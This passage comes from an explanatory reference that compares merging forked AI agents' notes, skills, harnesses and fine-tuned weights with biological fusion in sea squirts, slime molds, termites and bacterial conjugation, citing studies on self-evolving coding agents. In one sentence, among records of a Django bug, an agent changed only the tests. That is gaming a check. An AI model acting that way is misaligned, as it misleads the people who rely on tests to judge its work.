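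The method of merging made little difference. On contradictory tasks, applying both sets of edits succeeded 10% of the time, git's merge 14%, and a language model that resolved conflicts 16%. On complementary tasks, the figures were 51%, 54% and 54%. In many of the failures on contradictory tasks, both agents had done their jobs correctly, but git reported a conflict that none of the methods could resolve. In 53% of the failures on complementary tasks, the code merged cleanly, but the two halves used different names, function call forms or data shapes.

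However, the resolver was weak. It was a small model that Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had trained in *CooperBench* to settle trivial conflicts such as differences in formatting. An owner who merges two forks could instead give a leading model both finished branches, along with logs of why each fork made its edits. Mediratta and colleagues didn't test this, but the single agent's 62% suggests that knowing both aims helps a great deal. So does the 58% success rate on the contradictory tasks in another of their arrangements, where one agent knew both requests and gave each to a subagent.

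In Khatua and colleagues' experiments, letting agents message each other while they worked reduced text conflicts but did not raise the success rate. Agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both now old models, completed 25% of the paired tasks, about half the rate of one agent doing both jobs. Mediratta and colleagues found small gains from messages with newer models, but the agents used more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes).

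Agents that work in sequence avoid the merge, but work can still be lost. On contradictory tasks, the second agent overwrote the first agent's code in 23% of hand-offs. Showing it the edit history made this worse, apparently because it mistook the earlier changes for failed attempts at its own task. Without the history, it sometimes treated the same lines as existing behavior and built on them. Fork B might likewise overwrite fork A's work if it is asked to merge A into itself.

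An owner who reruns a language model's merge of prose notes may also get a different file. *S-Bus* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini merge the same conflicting texts twice, and in two thirds of 45 cases the two results shared less than 60% of their words. The results may still have meant the same thing, and the model is small and old.

### Keeping one branch and deleting the rest

Many systems avoid merging by keeping one branch and discarding the others. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a file system for agents that try several solutions to one problem at once. Each attempt runs in a branch with its own view of the files, and the original becomes read-only while the attempts run. The first branch to succeed "commits", meaning the system applies its changes to the original. The system then invalidates the other branches, which get an error if they try to commit later.

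This first-commit-wins rule exists because the siblings started from files that have since changed, so their edits could damage the committed result. The rule also prevents conflicts, since only one set of edits reaches the original. An accompanying software library offers other rules, such as running every attempt to the end and committing the one with the highest score. Branches can have their own branches, each of which commits to its immediate parent.

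First-commit-wins loses little when several branches attempt the same bug, because a project needs only one fix, but it loses a lot when forks have learned different things. If A finished its security work before B finished its writing, the rule would keep the security skill and delete the skill for release notes. In biological terms this is selection, which changes which branch has descendants but can't put skills from two branches into one agent. Wang and Zheng's system cannot combine the results of several branches, which they leave to future work.

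Other tools let the agent decide whether to merge. *Zeta-Lite* (Zhang, 2026) describes a database for agents that run in a web browser. An agent can fork the whole database, try something out, and then merge the fork's changes back or drop them.

### Rewriting one's own code after reading another's record

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which coding agents improve their own harnesses and learn from one another. Their language models stay fixed. The system keeps an archive of every working agent so far. Each round goes as follows.

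It begins by choosing two parents. Each agent in the archive gets the score

score = α × √n

where α is the agent's performance on coding tasks and n is its novelty, the average difference between the set of tasks it solves and the sets that its four most similar neighbors solve. The two highest scorers become the parents. The square root keeps novelty from outweighing performance.

Each parent then adds to a common pool all the patches that produced its current harness, along with its attempt at one randomly chosen task that it failed, the log of that attempt and the test result. For each parent, a language model reads the whole pool and writes directions for improving that parent's tools, workflow or prompts. Patching the parent's harness according to those directions produces a child. The two children take some coding tests, and those that run and can do basic coding join the archive.

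If forks A and B were the parents, A's child would have A's harness with a new patch and B's child would have B's harness with a different one, so each child would inherit code from only one parent. The other parent supplies information, which gets into the child's code only if a model selects it as useful and writes something based on it. The pool includes the other parent's patches, so the model could copy a tool almost word for word. But no step lines up the two programs and takes parts from each, as a three-way merge would.

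Weng and colleagues compared this with a version in which branches stay isolated. As in the earlier Darwin Gödel Machine, one parent at a time produces one child and learns only from its own record. They ran the isolated version for twice as many rounds so that both systems produced the same number of agents, 60 for SWE-bench Verified and 40 for Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

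| Measure | Shared records | Isolated branches |
|---|---|---|
| Success on SWE-bench Verified | 71.0% | 56.7% |
| Success on Polyglot | 88.3% | 68.3% |
| Key tools in the best agent | 8 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Earlier agents that contributed to the best agent | 17 | 9 |
| Average rounds to repair a planted bug | 1.4 | 5.0 |

The count of tools is the most direct evidence that sharing did something. The best isolated agent lacked four of the nine tools, and all four existed elsewhere in its own population, in branches that never passed them on. In the sharing system, five of the tools in the best agent came from different parents. (The ancestor count includes agents that supplied only information, which raises the question of what should count as an ancestor.)

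The success rates are harder to interpret. Weng and colleagues report only one full run per system, at about $13,000 each on SWE-bench, so the results can't show how much scores would vary by chance. The two SWE-bench figures may also cover different tasks. A single evaluation on 500 tasks can't produce 56.7%, because scores go up in steps of 0.2 points, but 34 successes out of 60 would. Apart from sharing, the systems differed in how they picked parents, one in pairs and the other singly.

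### Learning from the whole population

Two parents are a small sample of an archive with dozens of agents. *The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a population solves more tasks than its best member. In one run of group evolution on 60 tasks, other agents had solved nine that the best agent failed.

Population-Centered Evolution chooses a parent and a task, then gathers the records of every agent that has attempted the task. A program counts the outcomes. A language model compares the successes with the failures, writes an observation of at most 60 words about why they differ, and lists up to three files that may be responsible. In a second step, the same model checks the observation against the parent's code and proposes one change.

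In the 17 records for one Django bug, six agents had solved it, ten had submitted an empty patch and one had changed only the tests. Comparing the records showed that the part of the harness that decides when an attempt is over didn't check whether the agent had produced a patch. The child's harness has that check and allows a limited number of further tries if the patch is empty. As in group evolution, the child inherits one parent's code.

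With the same models and starting harness, this method scored 72.1% on SWE-bench and 96.7% on Polyglot, 3.2 and 5.9 points above group evolution. It used fewer tokens, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain. But these figures come from one main run of each method. Yan and colleagues ran each method twice on SWE-bench and three times on Polyglot. On Polyglot, the new method's best agents solved 59 or 60 of the 60 tasks used during evolution, clearly more than the 49 to 54 solved with group evolution. On SWE-bench, its best agents solved 45 tasks in both runs, compared with 43 and 41 for group evolution. On 140 further SWE-bench tasks that neither method had used, it solved 102 and group evolution solved 98, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

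The gap between a population and its best member also shrank, from an average of 14.2 points to 10.0 on SWE-bench and from 14.4 to 0.6 on Polyglot. Part of this gap is due to chance, not to skills spread among the agents that merging could combine. Agents don't solve the same tasks every time, so twenty agents with one try each will cover more tasks than one agent with one try, even if they are equally good. When Yan and colleagues tested the best Polyglot agent from group evolution five more times, it averaged 92.0% but solved each of the 60 tasks at least once, covering as many tasks as the whole population.

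They also tested whether the benefit came from the population or simply from more analysis. In one variant, the model that writes the observation was given only the parents' records. In another, it summarized each agent's record without comparing them. The best agents from these variants solved 55 and 56 of the 60 Polyglot tasks, close to the 54 from group evolution in the main run. The full method solved all 60. Each variant was run only once, but the result suggests that comparing agents matters more than the amount of material.

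### Recombining parts of harnesses

*HarnessBank*, by Luo, Xue and colleagues (2026), comes closest to crossing two harnesses. It sorts harnesses into a grid by where a change acts (the prompt, the supplied knowledge, the running code or the settings) and which kind of failure the change is meant to fix. Each cell keeps only its best harness. A cell is roughly like a locus, and the harnesses that compete for it are its variants.

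In each round, the system diagnoses the failures of the best harness so far. A separate agent then proposes new harnesses, either by inventing a change or by combining compatible changes from different cells. The system first tests these candidates on a small sample of tasks. A candidate advances only if its new code runs during the test and its improvement over its parent is statistically significant at the 5% level.

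On a web research benchmark, the winner combined two such changes. One dealt with a habit of the model, which sometimes used up its reasoning budget and returned nothing, and the other made the agent check its answer before submitting it. Success on new tasks rose from 16.9% to 30.8%. On most of the seven benchmarks the winning harness had parts from more than one cell, and the gains over the original harness ranged from 5.1 to 15.4 points. (The smallest, on SWE-bench, rested on 26 tasks and was within the range of chance.)

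These gains show that evolving a harness helps, but not that recombination does, because a single line of harnesses could have acquired both changes one after the other. Testing this would require running the system without recombination and keeping everything else the same. Luo and colleagues removed the statistical test to see what it contributed, but they didn't do the same for recombination.

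They did find that combining individually useful changes can make a harness worse. A change that made Gemini 3 Flash reason for longer raised its score on a mathematics benchmark by 15.3 points. Adding the same change to the harness that had evolved for a large Qwen model, which tended to reason too much, lowered the score by 15.7 points. Two forks on the same model wouldn't have this problem, but both might have lengthened the prompt to the limit of what the model handles well, and the merged prompt could then exceed it. A merged harness therefore needs its own tests, even if each part has passed.

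An owner can also keep both harnesses without merging their code. *Raven* (2026) describes a system in which a host agent gives parts of a task to separate agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, and passes files between them. One agent can still hand over something the next can't use, so the system checks each plan before any work begins.

### A donor with nothing to give

None of these experiments includes the control that would best show whether sharing works. If A improves after reading B's record, it may be because B discovered something useful. But A's model also received more text, more examples of failure and another pass over its own code, any of which might have helped even if B had discovered nothing.

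A better experiment would give A one of three things: B's real record, a record of the same length from an agent with no relevant discoveries, or a second record of A's own. If A improved equally in all three cases, the gain would not come from B. The isolated branches in Weng and colleagues' comparison had no second record, so the comparison can't separate these explanations. Their test with planted bugs has a similar weakness, because the faulty agent's partner was always free of the bug and its record showed what a working harness looks like. A partner with a different bug would have made the comparison fairer and would also have shown whether bad records do harm.

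Yan and colleagues came closest to this control in a small side experiment. They kept a parent, its code and its failed task fixed, replaced the partner's record with other material, and looked at what kind of change the model proposed. The other material included the partner's success on another task and three other agents' failures on the same task. They could make all the replacements in two cases, with five proposals for each kind of material. In one case, every proposal changed the agent's instructions, whatever the model had read. In the other, three or four of every five did, and the rest added new tools.

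So the type of change the model proposed hardly depended on whose record it read. This is only a weak reason to doubt that the partner's particular discoveries drive group evolution, because two changes to the instructions can differ completely in content, and the researchers didn't build these agents to see which worked better.

### Forks that have been fine-tuned apart

If the owner has fine-tuned the forks separately, their weights differ too. There is an obvious way to merge these numbers, which is to take the average of each pair. If the base has weights w, and fine-tuning changed them by a in fork A and by b in fork B, the average is

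w + (a + b)/2

Averaging weights looks easier than merging notes, because each weight in A already corresponds to the weight in the same position in B. But this works only because both forks started from the same base. Imagine a tiny network with two internal units, one that responds to dates and one that responds to names. Swapping the two units, along with their connections, gives a network that behaves identically. Averaging the original with the swapped version gives two units that each respond weakly to both dates and names. Networks trained separately from scratch can differ in this way across thousands of units. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to rearrange the units, so forks of one base tend to stay aligned. In *Model soups*, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) averaged image models fine-tuned from the same starting point with different training settings. The average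 was often more accurate than the best single model.

Those models had all learned the same task. If A learned security and B learned writing, the average contains only half of each change, which may be too little for either skill. With a saved base, the owner can compute a and b separately and add both in full, to get w + a + b. Whether that works depends on how much the changes interfere. Let L be the merged model's error on some task. For small changes, the error from adding both differs from what one would expect by adding up their separate effects, and the difference is approximately

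aᵀHb

where H is a table of numbers that describes how the effect of changing one weight depends on the others. If A and B changed weights that have little to do with each other, this term is close to zero and both skills can survive. Otherwise it grows with the size of both changes. If each fork moves twice as far from the base in the same direction, the interference is four times as large. The approximation itself also gets worse with distance, so for forks that have had long separate training it is not much of a guide.

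Some methods try to reduce the interference before merging. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav and colleagues, 2023) discards the smallest changes in each fork, then determines whether the remaining changes to each weight add up to an increase or a decrease. It averages only the changes in that direction. This is a selective merge with numbers as the entries. When forks differ, a plain average gives the merged agent a value that neither fork had, like recording the project's database as half SQLite and half Postgres.

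Averaging also never reports a conflict. It always produces a complete set of weights, even when the merged model has lost both skills, so the owner has to test that model on both the security work and the writing before deleting either fork.

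## Fusion: when two colonies or cells become one

Suppose the owner in the running example puts every entry from both forks into one agent and never starts A or B again. The closest process in biology is fusion, in which two living individuals join into one body that contains the cells or nuclei of both. Both sets of genes persist side by side, unchanged.

In mating, only an egg and a sperm fuse, each carrying half of a parent's genes. They form a new individual and the parents can live on, so mating adds at least one individual, while the fusion of two whole bodies leaves one fewer. When the offspring makes eggs or sperm, its paired chromosomes exchange pieces, so variants from both parents can end up on one chromosome. Fusion of whole bodies has no such step, though some fungal cells lose chromosomes after they fuse, which can have a similar effect.

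### Which sea squirts fuse

*Botryllus schlosseri* is a sea squirt that grows in shallow water as a colony of small, genetically identical bodies with a shared network of blood vessels. Every week the colony replaces all its bodies with new ones that grow from buds. As the colony spreads over a rock or dock, it may meet another colony, and the closed tips of the blood vessels at their edges touch first.

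De Tomaso and Rodriguez-Valbuena (2025) write in *Histocompatibility in Botryllus schlosseri and the origins of adaptive immunity* that blood cells of one type collect in the touching tips whether or not the colonies are compatible. If the colonies are compatible, the tips join and become an ordinary vessel, and blood flows through both colonies. If they are incompatible, the tips leak, the blood cells release their contents, and a spot of dark pigment forms where the colonies met. Neither reaction occurs when a tip touches a different species or a stone.

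A single locus called *fuhc* determines whether two colonies fuse. Each colony has two copies, usually different variants, and two colonies fuse if they share one or both variants. More than 100 breeding experiments around the world confirm that compatibility is inherited as a single locus, but it is less clear which gene within the locus matters. *Botryllus schlosseri as a Unique Colonial Chordate Model* (2021) names one gene, whereas De Tomaso and Rodriguez-Valbuena describe at least seven candidates.

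Most populations have more than 300 variants, so strangers rarely match. If there were exactly 300, all equally common, two unrelated colonies with two different variants each would share at least one with a probability of

1 − (298 × 297) / (300 × 299) ≈ 1.3%

Full siblings whose parents had four different variants between them would match 75% of the time, and two pieces of the same colony always match. A shared variant is therefore a rough sign of kinship. Forks of one agent come from a single base, like pieces of one colony, so they would always pass this test.

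Two colonies that can each fuse with a third can't always fuse with each other. De Tomaso and Rodriguez-Valbuena point out that a colony with variants *a* and *b* can fuse with an *a/d* colony on one side and a *b/e* colony on the other, although those two share no variants and would reject each other. Similarly, two notes in MELD can each be similar to a third without being similar to each other.

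### What happens inside a fused colony

*Increased collective migration correlates with germline stem cell competition* (Fentress and De Tomaso, 2023) reports that only blood-forming cells and germline stem cells, which give rise to eggs and sperm, move between the partners after fusion. A body in a fused colony can therefore consist of one partner's tissues and produce the other partner's sperm.

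An experiment in *The Onset of Whole-Body Regeneration in Botryllus schlosseri* (2022) supports the idea that tissues stay put. The researchers removed every body and bud from 36 fused colonies, and in seven of them new bodies grew from the blood vessels. They compared DNA from the new bodies' stomachs with DNA from the two original colonies. At a marker that clearly distinguished the partners, six of the seven bodies matched the colony on whose side they had grown. But the separation may not be complete, because *Heritable germ and somatic cell lineage competitions in chimeric colonial protochordates* (Stoner, Rinkevich and Weissman, 1999) used similar markers and found that the partners' cells competed for other organs as well as for the reproductive ones.

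A fused colony may last a few days or a lifetime. *High fusibility and chimera prevalence in an invasive colonial ascidian* (2019) lists faster growth and better survival among the possible benefits of fusion in marine invertebrates, and unstable development among the drawbacks. Sometimes one partner absorbs the other, usually during the weekly turnover, when the colony is already breaking down its old bodies. The survivor may then pass on the absorbed partner's genes instead of its own. Kloc, Halasa and colleagues (2024), in *Invertebrate Immunity, Natural Transplantation Immunity, Somatic and Germ Cell Parasitism*, describe cases in which the absorbed partner's germ cells took over the survivor's reproductive organs.

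Fentress and De Tomaso studied such takeovers by cutting colonies into pieces, so they could repeat a meeting between the same two partners. They put pieces of two colonies next to each other on glass slides. If the pieces fused, they kept them for at least six weekly cycles, then took ten testes and determined which partner each came from. They did this three times for every pair. They counted a pair as having a winner and a loser only if every testis in all three trials came from the same partner, which happened in 15% of the pairs that could fuse. If the partners are evenly matched, both produce sperm, although each testis comes from only one of them.

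A takeover can last for years, even after the two colonies are cut apart. *Stem Cells and Innate Immunity in Aquatic Invertebrates* (Ballarin, Karahan and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which researchers separated colonies that had been fused for some days, then bred from them. Offspring with the former partner's genes appeared for 15 generations of budding.

The ability to win lies in the stem cells. A winner's stem cells produce eggs or sperm when researchers transplant them into a loser, but a loser's stem cells do not when transplanted into a winner. To find out why, Fentress and De Tomaso put stem cells from three pairs on one side of a porous filter and, on the other, a chemical that growing reproductive organs release. Within four hours, more of the winners' cells had crossed, and they moved in larger clusters. In living colonies, the winners' cells had only a slight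 advantage in reaching the places where eggs and sperm form, so speed may not be the whole explanation. But the results suggest that a lineage can win because its cells arrive first, whether or not its genes are better for the colony.

This danger probably explains why *fuhc* has so many variants. A colony that loses its germline may go on living, but it will have no more descendants. A strict test for fusion makes it less likely that an unrelated colony's stem cells will get in.

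### Slime molds that share what they have learned

In sea squirts, fusion combines different genes, but forks usually differ in what they have learned. The slime mold *Physarum polycephalum* is a better comparison for them. It is a single giant cell with many nuclei and no nervous system. If a researcher cuts it in two, both halves live on as genetically identical individuals, and they fuse if they meet again. The researcher can therefore give the halves different experiences before putting them back together, much as the owner does with A and B.

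Vogel and Dussutour (2016), in *Direct transfer of learned behaviour via cell fusion in non-neural organisms*, did this with habituation, a simple form of learning in which a response to a harmless stimulus weakens with repetition. They placed food at the end of a small gel bridge. Slime molds avoid salt, and those that met a salty bridge for the first time took about twice as long to cross as those on a plain one. After crossing a salty bridge every day for five days, the slime molds no longer slowed down. The aversion returned after two days on plain bridges.

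For the main experiment, the researchers trained 2,190 slime molds on salty bridges for five days, while another 2,190 crossed plain ones. On the sixth day they let the slime molds fuse in groups of two, three or four, in 19 arrangements that differed in how many members had been trained and where they were. Each fused slime mold then had to cross a salty bridge. Vogel and Dussutour scored it by the formula

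habituation index = (T₀ − T) / T₀

where T is its crossing time and T₀ is the average time for fused slime molds with no trained members. A score of 0 means that it was as slow as the untrained ones, and a score of 0.5 that it took half as long.

Every group with at least one trained member did better than the untrained groups, even when three of the four members had never been exposed to salt. The score rose with the share of trained members up to about 40%, then leveled off at 0.47. In mixed groups, the arm that reached the food first came from an untrained member 72% of the time, so the trained members were not simply leading the others to it.

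Vogel and Dussutour also tested how long the transfer takes. They let pairs fuse, separated them after one hour or three, and tested each slime mold alone. Untrained partners separated after one hour still avoided salt, but those separated after three hours crossed it about as well as the trained ones. They tested no times in between, so the minimum could be anywhere from just over one hour to three. Their photographs show veins between the partners after two hours.

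It is debatable whether one slime mold taught another. Reid (2023), in *Thoughts from the forest floor*, objects that once two cells have fused and mixed their contents, it is wrong to call the two regions separate individuals. This seems right for the groups that crossed the bridge while fused. It matters less for the pairs that the researchers separated, since these were two individuals again. But after three hours of mixing, the "untrained" one presumably contained material from its partner, so it was not the same slime mold as before.

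The material may have been salt. In *Memory inception and preservation in slime moulds* (2019), Boussard, Delescluse and colleagues fed slime molds salty food for six days and found that they contained about ten times as much sodium as the controls. Those with more sodium showed less aversion to salt, and the slime molds got rid of most of the sodium when they returned to plain food. The researchers also put drops of salt water on untrained slime molds and gave them two hours to absorb it. These took as long as the controls to start exploring a salty dish but then spread faster. So absorbed salt can reproduce part of the effect of training.

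If the salt itself is the memory, fusion may just spread it through a larger body. Vogel and Dussutour argued against dilution because the score did not rise in a straight line with the share of trained members. But that only rules out a response proportional to the amount of the diluted substance. If the effect of salt levels off above a certain concentration, a diluted dose could still have the full effect.

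The mechanism is not settled. Reid describes a later study with the opposite result, in which repeated contact with salt made slime molds avoid it more, perhaps because more salt had built up inside them. Nishi, Tero and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*, still think the mechanisms of habituation in this species haven't been explored enough.

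### The missing experiment with two lessons

In all these fusions, only one side had learned something. Forks A and B have each learned something, so the closest match would be to fuse a slime mold trained on salt with one trained on quinine, a bitter substance that slime molds also avoid but can get used to. Slime molds used to quinine still avoid caffeine, so their training is specific, and a test could tell the two lessons apart.

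In *The blob can learn* (2016), the French research organization CNRS, where Dussutour works, described this experiment as a next step. Its *Slime mould absorbs substances to memorise them* (2019) reported that the team was still trying to find out whether one slime mold can remember several substances at once. No result of the fusion experiment seems to have appeared since, and Reid's review, which covers the original fusion work, doesn't mention one.

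In a fused pair, each kind of training has a share of one half, above the 40% at which the response to salt leveled off. If quinine works the same way, the pair should cross both kinds of bridge about as well as a fully trained slime mold. If four slime molds trained on four substances fused, each share would be only a quarter, and all four responses should be weaker.

Written memory isn't diluted like this. A's security skill is just as long and detailed in a merged agent, however many other skills are stored with it, although the agent may find it less often. If a slime mold's memory is a concentration, fusing two molds is more like averaging the weights of two fine-tuned forks, which leaves half of each change, than like combining the forks' notes.

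### Termite colonies that merge

Insect colonies can also fuse, although the insects' bodies stay separate. Johns, Howard and colleagues (2009), in *Nonrelatives inherit colony resources in a primitive termite*, staged meetings between unrelated colonies of the dampwood termite *Zootermopsis nevadensis*, which in nature can meet under the bark of the same log. Kings or queens died in fights, and the survivors of both colonies then cooperated as one colony. Some workers later developed into replacement kings and queens. These replacements came from either or both colonies, and some from different colonies bred with each other.

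This is fusion followed by mating. The merger put two sets of genes into one colony without mixing them, and new combinations arose only when termites from different original colonies had offspring. For agents, a union merge can likewise be a first step. It puts A's and B's skills in the same memory, where the agent may later write a new skill that draws on both.

A fused sea squirt colony starts with two working germlines, one of which may displace the other, whereas the termite colonies often lost a king or queen at the start, and either side could supply the replacement. An owner who merges two agents faces a similar choice between their persona files, since one agent may not be able to follow two sets of basic instructions.

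### How well fusion describes a merge of A and B

The comparison below is this reference's own. It assumes that the owner performs a union merge and then retires A and B.

| | Fused sea squirts | Fused slime molds | Union merge of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What mixes | Blood and germline stem cells | The contents of the cells | Notes and skills |
| What stays separate | Most other tissues | Little or nothing | Nothing, if one harness runs the agent |
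| What a later separation restores | Two colonies, possibly with one germline | Two slime molds, both with the training | Either fork's entries, if they have labels |
| How to keep an original | Cut off a piece before fusion | Cut off a piece before fusion | Save the files |

Fusion fits the notes and skills well. The merged agent has both skills and both database notes, and nobody has decided which note is right. A fused colony likewise contains both partners' variants at every locus where they differ.

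The harness file fits less well, because both forks edited the same line and a single program can't simply keep both versions. In a fused sea squirt colony, the partners keep their own bodies and share only their circulation. That is more like two agents with separate harnesses that begin to use one memory. Letta's fork command sets this up by default, except that its copies share a memory from the start. A slime mold, whose contents mix throughout, is a better match for a merge that ends with one agent and one harness.

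Keeping the originals is much easier with agents than with sea squirts or slime molds. A researcher can cut a piece off either organism before fusion and grow it separately, but that piece keeps changing, and the part that fused can't be recovered. Saved copies of A and B stay exactly as they were at the time of the merge. If the merged agent turns out badly, the owner can restart both from those copies and try a different merge.

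Unlike colonies, agents can also have a record of their base, the last version they shared. The reaction at *fuhc* compares only the two colonies as they are now, so it can't show which of them has changed since their last common ancestor. A three-way merge uses the base, so it resembles fusion less than a plain union merge, which ignores it.

The biggest difference is that the agent's owner can check entries one at a time. A stem cell carries a complete set of genes, so if B's stem cells take over a colony, all of B's variants spread together, including any harmful ones. The owner can delete the wrong database note and keep everything else that B wrote. Once the owner does this, the merge is selective, and "fusion" no longer describes it well.

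### When one fork takes over from within

A union merge doesn't guarantee that both forks will influence the merged agent. The agent might keep all of A's notes in its files while B's notes determine nearly everything it does. This would be like a fused sea squirt colony that has one partner's bodies but produces only the other's sperm.

It could happen just because B wrote more. Suppose A wrote five notes a day and B wrote 20, and the merged agent loads the 20 newest notes at the start of each session, as the base did. On the day of the merge, about 16 of those 20 notes would be B's. Loading the 50 newest wouldn't help, because about 40 of them would be B's. B's notes would dominate because they were numerous and recent, whether or not they were true or useful, much as a line of stem cells may take over by moving faster.

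The effect could also outlast the notes that caused it. If the merged agent writes 25 notes a day, then after one day the 20 newest notes all date from after the merge, and the agent no longer loads anything that B wrote. But it wrote the new notes with mostly B's notes in its prompt, so they may repeat what B believed.

An imbalance is not always a takeover. If the owner now wants only release notes, B's entries should dominate because they are the relevant ones. "Takeover" is a better word for cases where B's entries also determine the agent's behavior on tasks where A's are better. For example, the merged agent might have A's skill at reviewing code for security holes in its files, but not use it and so review no better than B did.

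An owner could test for this by removing entries, as Cloos and colleagues did with their agents' notes. The owner would give tasks from both forks' weeks to the complete merged agent, a version without A's entries and a version without B's. If the version without A's entries does as well as the complete one on security tasks, but the original A does better than both, the merge has kept A's knowledge without making it usable. The owner could also rebuild the merged agent several times from the saved forks, as Fentress and De Tomaso repeated their pairings, to see whether the same fork dominates each time. Nobody seems to have published such a test on merged forks.

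In sea squirts, a takeover can persist after someone separates the colonies. To check for a similar effect in the agent, the owner could delete every entry with B's label and see whether the agent goes back to behaving like A. It might not, because notes written after the merge can depend on B's beliefs. For example, the merged agent might have written, "Keep the new export script compatible with SQLite." That note relies on B's belief about the database but is labeled as the merged agent's, so deleting B's entries would leave it in place. Unless each new note also records which older notes it relied on, the only sure way to remove B's influence is to restart the saved copy of A and lose everything the merged agent has learned since.

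## Conjugation and other horizontal gene transfer

An owner who wants fork A to write release notes can copy fork B's skill file into A's memory without merging the forks or changing anything else in either one. Bacteria do something similar when one cell passes a plasmid to another. The best-studied case is the F plasmid of *Escherichia coli*, a ring of about 108,000 base pairs (the paired letters of DNA) that carries the genes for its own transfer.

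### How the F plasmid moves

A donor, a cell with the plasmid, grows a long, thin tube called a pilus. Chen, Bukys and colleagues (2025), in *Structure of the conjugation surface exclusion protein TraT*, compare the pilus to a retractable grappling hook. The pilus attaches to a recipient, a cell without the plasmid, and pulls the two cells together. Sometimes DNA can also travel through the pilus while the cells are still apart.

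A cluster of proteins called the relaxosome sits at a fixed place on the plasmid, the origin of transfer. Williams, Raffl and colleagues (2025) worked out its structure in *Cryo-EM Structure of the relaxosome, a complex essential for bacterial mating*. Once the cells touch, one of the proteins cuts one of the plasmid's two strands and stays attached to the cut end. How contact triggers the cut is still unknown. A second molecule of the same protein unwinds the strands, and the cut strand passes into the recipient.

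Each strand of DNA determines the other, so the donor can make a new partner for the strand it kept, and the recipient can make one for the strand it received. Couturier, Virolle and colleagues (2023) used fluorescent markers to watch this happen in living cells (*Real-time visualisation of the intracellular dynamics of conjugative plasmid transfer*). In 83% of transfers the recipient completed the second strand, on average four minutes after the first appeared. The plasmid doubled about ten minutes later.

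The first genes to enter start working before the second strand exists. One of them suppresses the recipient's response to DNA damage. The genes for transfer enter last, and after 60 to 90 minutes their proteins reach the levels found in established donors. By then the recipient can probably pass the plasmid on.

Two of the late proteins keep out further copies, which biologists call exclusion. TraT hinders other donors from pairing with the cell, and TraS blocks the DNA if they pair anyway. Because these proteins appear late, 40% of the new carriers observed by Couturier and colleagues took in at least one more copy, nearly always from the same donor. It isn't clear how TraT works. The review *Type IV secretion systems* suggests that it might trap the pilus. Chen and colleagues found that TraT's opening is only half as wide as the pilus shaft, though the pilus tip may have a different shape.

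Waksman (2019) emphasizes in *From conjugation to T4S systems in Gram‐negative bacteria* that conjugation runs one way, from donor to recipient. The donor loses no genes, because it rebuilds the strand it transferred. Conjugation also produces no new individual. Olsen, Tribble and colleagues (2013), in *Bacterial sex in dental plaque*, contrast this with sex in animals and plants, which involves the fusion of gametes and reproduction. Copying the release-notes skill from B to A is also one-way, takes nothing from B and creates no new agent. Unlike a copied file, though, the recipient's plasmid includes a physical part of the original, the strand the donor transferred.

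### When the plasmid brings other genes along

The F plasmid sometimes inserts itself into the donor's chromosome. The cut still happens at the origin of transfer, but the strand that leaves now continues into the chromosome and takes ordinary genes with it. Given enough time, the whole chromosome can move into the recipient, always in the same order from the same starting point. Early geneticists used this to map the genes of *E. coli*, recording how long each gene took to arrive and using minutes as the map's unit of distance.

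The full transfer takes about 100 minutes, and the cells usually separate before then. The recipient therefore gets mostly genes that lie close behind the starting point. It rarely becomes a donor, because the plasmid's transfer genes arrive last. The fragment cannot copy itself as a plasmid does, so its genes last only if the recipient builds them into its own chromosome.

Something similar would happen if A copied B's notes in alphabetical order and the connection dropped halfway. A would get the notes whose file names came first, regardless of their value.

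Bacteria also acquire genes without conjugation. In transformation, a cell takes up loose DNA from its surroundings, often from dead cells. In transduction, a virus carries a piece of one host's DNA into the next. An agent that downloads a skill from a public library resembles a cell in transformation, since the agent that first wrote the skill may no longer exist. An agent that installs a software package for another purpose and gets a skill along with it resembles a cell in transduction.

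### Adding a gene or replacing one

Incoming DNA can add a gene that the recipient lacked or replace the recipient's version of a gene with the donor's. Kloub, Gosselin and colleagues (2024) write in *Investigating Additive and Replacing Horizontal Gene Transfers Using Phylogenies and Whole Genomes* that studies of horizontal transfer usually don't distinguish between the two. They wrote a program that does and applied it to 103 genomes of *Aeromonas*, a group of bacteria that live in water and in animals.

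For each transferred gene, the program examines the recipient's three closest relatives. If one of them has the gene among the same neighboring genes, the recipient probably had a version too, and the transfer replaced it. If none has the gene, the transfer probably added it. Within a species, about 27,000 of 31,187 transfers were replacements. The share of additions grew with the distance between donor and recipient.

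Copying the release-notes skill into A is an addition, because A has no such skill. Overwriting A's Postgres note with B's SQLite note is a replacement. An added skill may be useless or get in the way, but a bad replacement erases a correct entry.

A single transfer can both add and remove genes. Ely (2020), in *Recombination and gene loss occur simultaneously during bacterial horizontal gene transfer*, studied a strain of *Caulobacter crescentus* with 114 insertions from a close relative. The incoming DNA matched the recipient's on either side of the new genes, and it replaced whatever the recipient had in between. Similarly, if agent B's skill has the same file name as an unrelated skill of A's, copying it into A adds B's skill and deletes A's.

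### Distance as a barrier

An incoming DNA strand has to pair with the recipient's version of a gene before it can replace it, and the pair has a mismatch wherever the letters differ. *Speciation of Genes and Genomes* describes how the repair system stops the replacement. A repair protein binds to the mismatch, a second protein joins it, and they bring in an enzyme that pulls the strands apart. Bacteria without a working repair system can recombine DNA that differs by as much as 20%.

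*A non-canonical mismatch repair pathway in prokaryotes* reports measurements from bacteria that use another repair protein, called NucS:

| Identity of the two sequences | Recombination rate with NucS (× 10⁻⁶) | Rate without NucS (× 10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.42 | 2.86 |
| 95% | 0.468 | 1.41 |
| 90% | 0.0171 | 0.182 |
| 85% | 0.00647 | 0.0336 |

A 10% difference in sequence reduced the recombination rate about 140-fold with NucS and about 16-fold without it, so repair is only part of the barrier. *Whole genome phylogenies reflect the distributions of recombination rates* cites an estimate that each 1% of difference halves the rate, but finds that rates vary far more among strains of *E. coli* than this rule would predict, so something besides sequence must matter too. In a simulation, Hanage, Spratt and colleagues (2006, *Modelling bacterial speciation*) found that where sequence difference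 does limit recombination, it can keep strains in separate clusters even if recombination is frequent.

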